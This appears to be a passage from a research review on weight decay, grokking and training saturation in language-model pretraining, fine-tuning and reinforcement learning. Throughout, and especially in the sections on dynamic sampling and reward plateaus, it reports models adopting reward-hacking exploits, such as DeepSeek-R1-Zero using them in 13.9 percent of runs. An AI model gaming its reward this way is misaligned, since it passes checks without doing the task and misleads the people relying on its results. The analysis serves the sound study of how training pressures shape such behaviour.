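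When a model sees its training data only once, weight decay also has little overfitting to prevent, because memorising old passages does not help much with new ones. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 124 million parameters and found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay. Yet weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss, although we would expect a penalty that competes with the fit to raise it.

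D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this effect of weight decay to the size of the updates. Adam-type updates barely depend on the size of the gradient, so they are larger relative to the weights when the weight norm is small. Weight decay shrinks the norm and so raises the effective learning rate, η/‖θ‖. They also trained a model without decay, adjusting its learning rate to match this ratio throughout training. In single precision, its loss followed the same curve as the loss with decay. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, decay also prevented divergence: at a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without it diverged late in training, while runs with it stayed stable.

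Weight decay in pretraining therefore mostly changes how the model descends the primary loss. Later work shows that the best amount depends on how much text the model is trained on. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) describe 0.1 as the usual default. When they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss, but at 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a result that fits this trend: a billion-parameter model trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens converged faster without weight decay.

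However, the pretraining loss does not measure all the effects of weight decay. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 12 tasks and found that models pretrained with more than the default decay generally learned the tasks better, sometimes despite a higher pretraining loss. Decay might also change how often a model tries an exploit when reinforcement learning begins, but the study did not test this.

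### Grokking during pretraining

Two recent studies looked for grokking in pretraining, and both found delays between one kind of success and another. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on related test questions often rose long after the loss on a group of passages had levelled off. The delay tended to be longer for passages that the model memorised later. They call the effect local because the whole model did not grok at any single point.

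A flat loss on some passages does not mean that the primary objective has saturated, because the model was still training on everything else, and those updates changed the same weights. Part of the pattern also comes from the analysis. Li, Fan and Zhou sorted test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group had to jump around that checkpoint.

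Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect, and that the definition of grokking uses the training loss without a validation set. They tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, counting a model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They split the pairs into those whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text and those whose key phrase did not. For five grammatical patterns, small models reached 80 percent accuracy on the first group before the second. A sixth pattern showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

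Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long delays, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But phrases that appear in the text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner anyway. The random splits do not rule this out. Muckatira and colleagues also studied only the first 2,000 training steps, deliberately avoiding the saturated phase. The delays they found occurred while the model was still learning basic grammar from the primary loss.

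These studies give some support to the idea that large models learn through many small delayed transitions. They don't show that regularization causes the transitions, and neither tests what happens after the pretraining loss stops falling.

### Fine-tuning can saturate

Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset with one fixed answer per prompt. A large model can memorise those answers, so its training loss can approach zero. Long Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through their example answers when they trained InstructGPT in 2022, although the loss on held-out answers began to rise after the first pass. Human raters still preferred the models that trained longer. This looks a little like grokking, but the training loss could still fall during the extra passes, and that is enough to explain why the model kept changing.

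Many fine-tuning runs stop well before the loss saturates. Lyu and colleagues, for example, made two passes over 2,000 answers before starting reinforcement learning. Even when the loss saturates, there are too few updates for weight decay to shrink the weights much. Ten passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take 3,125 updates. With a learning rate of 10^(−5) and a decay coefficient of 0.1, decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.3 percent over those updates.

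### Reinforcement learning discards solved problems

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems tends to saturate one problem at a time. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that many later papers build on, reports that the number of problems whose sampled answers are all correct keeps increasing during training. These problems contribute no policy gradient. DAPO therefore uses dynamic sampling, which draws extra problems and discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full of problems with both correct and wrong answers.

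If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers passes this filter with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 answers per problem, a model that is right 99 percent of the time produces a group with both right and wrong answers 15 percent of the time, so filling a batch takes about 7 times as many problems as the batch holds. At 99.9 percent, it takes 63 times as many. The filter selects problems that leave room for improvement, but it does not create that room. If a model solved every problem, the batch would never fill, and training would stall rather than continue under other pressures.

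Dynamic sampling can also give more weight to an exploit that earns reward on a few otherwise unsolved problems. It fills the batch only with groups that carry a gradient, filtering out the many others that would dilute the exploit's updates. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the filter mostly discards very hard problems, because their groups usually contain only failures, and so biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) tries to correct this bias by increasing the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems. If the scorer mistook an exploit for a correct answer, the exploit would get the same increase.

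Recent recipes often leave out the KL penalty as well. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO with dynamic sampling by default and has no KL term, and Lyu and colleagues also trained without one. Both recipes use asymmetric clipping, which lets an answer's probability rise further in one update than it can fall. This helps preserve variety, but clipping only limits updates that come from the reward, so it has no effect when every advantage is zero.

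### How fast weight decay acts

The table compares the time scale of weight decay under AdamW, 1/(ηλ) updates, with the length of several kinds of training run. The last column shows how much the weights would shrink if nothing opposed the decay. The fine-tuning row repeats the example above, and the last row assumes eight updates per step and the usual decay coefficient for pretraining.

| Training | η | λ | Time scale (updates) | Length (updates) | Shrinkage |
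|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking (Truong and colleagues, main setting) | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | about 3,100 | 95% |
| One-pass pretraining (D'Angelo and colleagues) | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 17,000 | 50,000 | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, illustrative | 10^(−5) | 0.1 | 1 million | 3,125 | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem (Wang and colleagues) | 10^(−6) | 0.01 | 100 million | 16,000 | 0.016% |
| Reinforcement learning for 300 steps, illustrative | 10^(−6) | 0.1 | 10 million | 2,400 | 0.024% |

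The pretraining figure accounts for a learning rate that falls to a tenth of its peak. The weights in that run did not actually shrink by 81 percent, because the gradient of the loss kept rebuilding them. The figure for reinforcement learning depends mostly on the learning rate. *Learning from Hard Prompts* and Lyu and colleagues both use 10^(−6), which is common.

Rounding may remove even the tiny effect of weight decay in the one-problem experiment. With those settings, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − 10^(−8), which rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. Wang and colleagues note that their training software creates the model in single precision. Unless the optimizer does this multiplication in a higher precision, their runs with weight decay applied none, just like the runs without it.

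A fair ablation of weight decay would need a much larger λ, about 60, for the decay time scale to match the 16,000 updates of the one-problem run. Adam usually changes a weight by at most about η per update, while decay changes it by ηλ|θ|. With λ at 60, decay would exceed a full Adam step for every weight larger than about 0.017 in size. Weights of that size are common in language models, so the model might lose much of what it learned in pretraining before any slower drift could appear.

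### Whether reward is still rising when training stops

Published runs vary widely in length. *Learning from Hard Prompts* stops training after 200 steps, by which time accuracy has stabilised. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, cites work in which reasoning kept improving over thousands of steps, so its own recipe includes a prolonged training phase.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the reward on held-out problems with a curve that flattens gradually:

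R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the starting reward and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 90 percent of the gain at 9 times C_mid and 99 percent at 99 times C_mid. The curve can therefore look flat while the reward is still rising.

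The ceiling can also be well below full reward. If A is 0.6, 40 percent of attempts still fail after the curve flattens, and many groups still produce a policy gradient. The reward has saturated in the sense that it no longer improves, but an exploit could still raise it substantially.

Plateaus are sometimes reversible, which is further evidence that more reward was available. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute many plateaus to a loss of variety in the model's answers. They controlled this variety by discarding some of the better-rewarded or worse-rewarded samples, and their models kept improving for up to four times as long. *BroRL* (2025) restarted learning in a stalled model by sampling more answers per problem. Larger groups of answers are much more likely to include rare behaviours, whether correct solutions or exploits. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1 percent per answer appears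 in 0.8 percent of groups of 8 but in 40 percent of groups of 512.

The controlled studies of exploits mostly concern this phase, in which reward is still available. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, each exploit became established on hard problems, after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. The evidence for large models is less direct. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9 percent. The rest of their training also differed, and tests of finished models cannot show whether the reward was still rising when R1-Zero began using exploits.

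### Longer runs, repeated data and stronger decay

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking may become relevant as developers run out of high-quality text, because training much longer on the same text could move a model from memorisation to a general solution.

Repeating text brings pretraining closer to the grokking experiments. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that with the usual weight decay of 0.1, more passes over the same 200 million tokens eventually raised the validation loss. The best setting they found for a model with 1.4 billion parameters was 8 passes with a decay of 3.2 and a learning rate of 0.001. This decay and learning rate give a time scale of about 310 updates, even shorter than in the main grokking experiment. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) needed a decay of up to 1.6 for a small model trained on many repeats of its data.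 When *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* made 96 passes over a billion tokens, removing the decay severely harmed a standard language model.

Developers who repeat data have good reason to use weight decay that acts as fast as it does in grokking. It is much less clear whether their runs would also reach saturation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned the number of passes over the data and the strength of decay together to get the lowest validation loss, and the best runs ended after 8 or 16 passes. Decay in such runs probably limits memorisation from the start, whereas in grokking it replaces a memorised solution later. Their results do not rule out a late recovery after far more passes, since validation loss in the original grokking experiment also rose for a long time before it fell.

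*Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million updates to wait for such a recovery, but none appeared. The model answered about 98 percent of the familiar kinds of problem correctly but none of the 40 held-out combinations. This was a single run, and other settings might have produced a recovery.

If repeated data did bring back the post-convergence regime, the pressure might favour more than just a small norm. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained image classifiers for many passes over the data, and found that runs with the same norm and training loss could have different test errors, depending on the learning rate used earlier in training. They propose that weight decay keeps the loss from vanishing, so the gradients stay noisy, and that this noise favours the same kind of solution as label noise does.

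In reinforcement learning, weight decay would have little effect even if runs were much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that compute for this stage grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. But even if the one-problem run had lasted a hundred times as long, weight decay would have shrunk the weights by only 1.6 percent, ignoring rounding.

A higher learning rate would matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues give 10^(−6) to 10^(−4) as the typical range. At the top of that range, with a decay of 0.1, the time scale falls to 100,000 updates, and a run of 3,000 steps with eight updates each would shrink the weights by about 21 percent. But developers mostly use such high rates to train adapters, where decay pulls the model back toward its starting point. If the original model rarely used the exploit, this pull would work against the exploit.
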